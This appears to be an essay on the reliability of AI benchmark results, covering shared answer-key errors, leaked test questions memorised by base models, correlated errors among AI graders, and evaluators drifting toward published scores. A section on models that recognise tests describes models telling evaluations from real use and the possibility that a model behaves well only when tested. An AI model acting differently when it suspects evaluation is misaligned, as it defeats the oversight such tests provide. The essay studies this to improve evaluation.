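Two results are independent to the degree that they don't share sources of error. Two good tests will give similar scores because both depend on the model's ability, and that doesn't make them less independent. But results from different organisations can share many sources of error.

| What they share | How two wrong results come to agree |
|---|---|
| Test items | Both teams use the same ambiguous questions |
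| Answer key | The same correct answers lose points |
| Software | One bug changes both scores |
| Automated grader | It accepts the same wrong answers |
| Contamination | The model remembers the answers, whoever asks |
| Copied scores | One measurement appears twice |
| A model that recognises tests | It changes its behaviour for every evaluator |

A shared scoring format can also make two benchmarks rank models similarly, as in the study of 56 benchmarks.

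Errors in the answer key can have a large effect on scores. *HLE-Verified* (2026) examined the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and revised 1,143 of them. The corrections raised the scores of eight leading models by an average of 7 to 10 points. Two teams could have run the original exam correctly and got the same score for a model, even though that score was several points too low.

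Switching to another benchmark doesn't always avoid the problem. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that errors from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro reappear unchanged in newer benchmarks that reuse their questions.

The database from Ghosh and colleagues helps a little with copied scores, because it records who reported each score and whether anyone else reported it. But the second report may be a copy of the first, like many of the comparison scores Türkoğlu examined.

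### Leaked test questions

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) looked for contamination in four base models, which are language models before the training that turns them into chatbots. Evaluators usually test a base model by showing it a few solved questions and then a new one, and they stop it once it has answered. In this study, the researchers let it keep writing.

A base model normally continues with more questions and answers in the same format. Some base models wrote other questions from the same test, in order and with the correct answers, although these questions weren't in the prompt. One model reproduced the misspelling "examble" from a HumanEval problem.

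The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, along with any options or context and the reference answer. They ignored only differences in capitalization and spacing. They then recalculated the models' ordinary scores on 20 benchmarks, with every leaked question marked wrong but still counted in the total.

| Base model | Average score | With leaked questions marked wrong | Drop |
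|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 | 16.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 5.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 | 1.5 |

Baidu's ERNIE fell from first place to last. Its 16.6-point drop doesn't measure how much it gained from the leaks, because the adjusted score gives no credit for leaked questions, even those it could have solved without the leak. On GSM8K, its score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%. About 80% of the questions had leaked, so it must have got about 86% of the others right. If those others were equally hard and the model had never seen them, memorization added only about 5 points on GSM8K. It may have seen them, though, because a model won't necessarily reproduce every question it has seen in this test.

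Some of the smaller drops may not come from leaks. WinoGrande, one of the 20 benchmarks, consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, so a model given one can often write the other. Those matches could account for up to about 0.6 points of the drops for Hy3 and DeepSeek if the averages include them.

Rerunning GSM8K on ERNIE would give the same 91.2% every time, because the fault is in the model. A second benchmark might not reveal the fault either, since 96% of HumanEval and 85% of OpenBookQA, a science quiz, had leaked too. An evaluator who saw high scores in maths, programming and science would probably conclude that the model is good at everything.

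New questions are a better check. The same researchers tested two finished models on 89 familiar coding tasks and on altered versions of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0% on the altered versions, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The altered tasks may also have been harder, so memorisation may not explain all of the drop.

### Models that recognise a test

Leading models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could distinguish 413 transcripts of evaluations from 333 of real use. If you pick one transcript of each kind at random, the weakest models rate the evaluation as more test-like about 76% of the time and the best model does so 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the proprietary models, the newest from each company did best.

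This shows that models can recognise tests when asked, but not that they do so unprompted or behave differently as a result. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, because obviously dangerous requests look more like tests and are also easier to refuse. In one episode, the model's reasoning included the possibility that the right behaviour in the test was to refuse, but the model still carried out the instruction.

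*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites research by Knecht and colleagues which found that models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. That was sensible, because if a model behaves well only during tests, ten evaluators using different tests could all agree that it is safe.

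### How much shared errors reduce the evidence

Suppose n results each have a standard error of σ, and the errors of any two results have a correlation of ρ. The standard error of their average is

σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n).

If three independent results each have a standard error of 3 points, their average has a standard error of 3 × √(1/3) ≈ 1.7 points. If their errors correlate at 0.6, it is 3 × √(2.2/3) ≈ 2.6 points, which is only slightly better than the 3 points of a single result. Adding more results with the same correlation cannot bring it below σ√ρ, where σ is the standard error of each result and ρ is the correlation between their errors. In this example, that limit is about 2.3 points.

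The same formula gives the number of independent results that would be equally informative:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For the three correlated results, that is 3/2.2, or about 1.4.

Shared errors also make the results look more precise than they are. The shared part of the error shifts all three results together, so it doesn't affect the differences between them. With a correlation of 0.6, the results will typically have a standard deviation of only 3 × √0.4 ≈ 1.9 points. An evaluator who estimates the standard error of the average from that spread will get 1.9/√3 ≈ 1.1 points, less than half the true figure of 2.6.

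The three scores themselves can't reveal the correlation. To estimate it, evaluators need cases where they know the right answer.

### Language models make the same mistakes

Researchers have found that language models' errors are strongly correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from HELM. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

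Errors in the answer key may explain part of this agreement. If the key is wrong and two models both give the correct answer, this measure counts them as making the same mistake. Accurate models make few real mistakes, so errors in the key account for a larger share of their apparent mistakes.

Correlated errors matter most when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues tried using a model's own answers as the answer key. Each grader scored weaker models too high because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also scored stronger models too low because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. Two evaluators who use the same grader will therefore tend to agree on distorted scores.

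Using a panel of AI graders helps less when they tend to make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. He compared their answers on 1,000 pairs with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine graders were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so some answers counted as errors are minority opinions. But he also found an effective number of about two independent graders on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

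Newer and better graders can be even less independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. Each model picked the better response 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together gave only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent graders.

Adding weaker graders increases independence but doesn't necessarily improve the verdict. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones and got an effective number of 3.8, but the majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, versus 93.3% for the three leading models alone. Adding a different kind of automated grader may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of language models and specialised decision models were also correlated.

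Hossain and colleagues recommend checking graders on a small set of examples with trusted labels. For someone comparing two evaluations, having people regrade 100 answers will often be more useful than adding a tenth model to the panel.

### Drift towards published values

Two evaluators who share none of these things can still agree on a wrong number if one knows the other's result. The best-documented cases come from physics.

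*Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac, 2022) describes measurements of the speed of light that agreed closely but were all too low. A very careful experiment published in 1935 gave 299,774 km/s, and three later results from a different method were 299,771, 299,771 and 299,776. In 1942, Raymond Birge, the physicist for whom the Birge ratio is named, recommended 299,776 ± 4. The true value is about 299,792, so Birge's was off by four times its stated error.

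Birge later noted that eight results from that period, obtained by six investigators using four methods, agreed with each other about twice as well as their stated errors predicted. His explanation was that an investigator whose first results are far from the accepted value searches for sources of error until the result comes close to it, and then stops searching.

That may not be the whole explanation. Birge had himself reduced the stated error of the 1935 result by excluding observations he considered bad. With all the data included, the result was only about 1.3 standard errors from the true value.

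Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, showed that physicists had consistently understated their errors when measuring physical constants. That alone is evidence of overconfidence, not drift. They also found an exception that is better evidence of drift, which Jeng describes in *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*. Physicists comparing two versions of the ohm knew that the ratio should be one. Given their stated errors, there was only a 1 in 200 chance that their results would be as close to one as they were.

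Jeng also describes how Samuel Barnett measured a magnetic property of the electron and got 2.0 and 2.3. The correct value is about 2. After Barnett heard that Einstein and de Haas had got 1.02, he repeated his experiments and reported a value between 1.1 and 1.4.

The same thing could easily happen in AI evaluation. Suppose a model's true score is 72% and its developer has published 80%. An evaluator's setup has two faults: a short output limit that takes off 10 points, and a lenient grader that adds 8.

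| Run | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 70% |
| 2 | Raise the output limit | 80% |
| 3 | Correct the grader | 72% |

After the first run, the evaluator looks for the cause of the low score, finds the output limit and fixes it. The second run matches the published score, so the evaluator stops without doing the third. The evaluator has fixed a real fault and done nothing dishonest, but the final score is further from the true score than the first one was.

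It is unclear how often this happens, but one possible sign is results that agree too well. Suppose five evaluators each check a different published score, and chance gives each difference a standard error of 2.7 points. All five new scores should fall within 1 point of the published ones only about once in 500 times. If they do, the evaluators may have stopped searching once their scores matched, or others whose scores didn't match may not have published.

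### Blind analysis

In a blind analysis, researchers can't see their real results until they have made all their decisions about the analysis. To hide the results, a computer might add a secret number to the data or scramble the labels. In a 2015 essay in *Nature*, the social psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter called for more fields to use the method. In a Stanford News interview (2015), MacCoun said researchers can still do more analysis after seeing the results, but they have to label it "post-blind" and readers should give it less weight.

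Blind analysis can change a result. Jeng describes a group that was looking for free quarks, which should have electric charges of one third or two thirds of an electron's. The group measured charges of −0.343, 0.001 and +0.328, almost exactly what the theory predicted. When it added a secret offset to the data and repeated the calculations, it got +0.189 and +0.253, which fitted no major theory.

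The method needs at least two people, one to hide the results and one to plan the analysis, as Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* points out. In an AI evaluation, the first person could run the model and keep the scores secret. The second could check the prompt, the output limit and the grader on a sample of answers, and fix any faults without knowing whether each fix brings the score closer to the published one. They would then reveal the score and compare the two.

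Hiding the scores could also hide a score of 0%, which almost always means that something has broken. MacCoun discusses a similar worry about clinical trials, where a blinded team might not notice that patients are in danger. His answer is a separate monitoring team that can see the results. The person holding the scores could do that job by stopping the evaluation if the model does worse than guessing.

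MacCoun doesn't want to make blind analysis compulsory, and he says researchers should test its benefits and drawbacks like those of any other treatment. Blind analysis is probably too much trouble for a quick check of a setup. It also can't fix a leaked test or a wrong answer key, because those faults don't depend on what the evaluator knows.

### Published scores still catch real faults

Published scores are still worth comparing against, despite the risk of drift. Users noticed the problem with LLaMA-65B on Hugging Face's leaderboard only because its score didn't match Meta's. Comparison also exposed the mistake about the speed of light. After the Second World War, surveyors' radar measurements of distance didn't match those made on the ground. Carl Aslakson checked his equipment and calculations, found no fault that explained the gap, and worked out that a speed of 299,792.4 km/s would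 remove it.

Aslakson was willing to conclude that the published value was wrong. An evaluator who assumes the published score is right will find faults only in the new setup.

A match is also good evidence against any fault that the two evaluations are unlikely to share, such as a wrong setting when CAISI ran DeepSeek's model. An evaluator who suspects errors in the answer key or leaked questions needs a second evaluation with different questions, and one who doubts the grader needs a second evaluation with a different grader, preferably a person.

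### Safeguards against drift

Evaluators should decide which checks to do before they see a score, and do all of them even if the first score matches. In the example with the two faults, the evaluator could have planned to read 30 answers that the grader marked right and 30 that it marked wrong. After the second run, about one in ten of the answers marked right is wrong, so reading 30 of them gives a 96% chance of seeing at least one error. When a score looks too low, people tend to read only the answers marked wrong, and an evaluator who does this will not notice that the grader is lenient.

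Expected results need the same scrutiny as surprising ones because mistakes that favour expectations are easy to miss. Jeng cites a review of 21 psychology studies in which about two thirds of the recording errors favoured what the observer expected. He also describes the first physicists to measure the pressure of light, who reported agreement with theory to within 1%. Others later found several errors in their calculations, and the corrected results differed from theory by 10%. Jeng suspects that the physicists would have checked their work more carefully if the errors had made the agreement worse.

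Evaluators should also record the date, reason, changes and score for every rerun. In the example, the record would show that the evaluator got a score of 70%, raised the output limit, and stopped as soon as the score reached 80%. Readers could then ask whether anyone had looked for faults that made the score too high.
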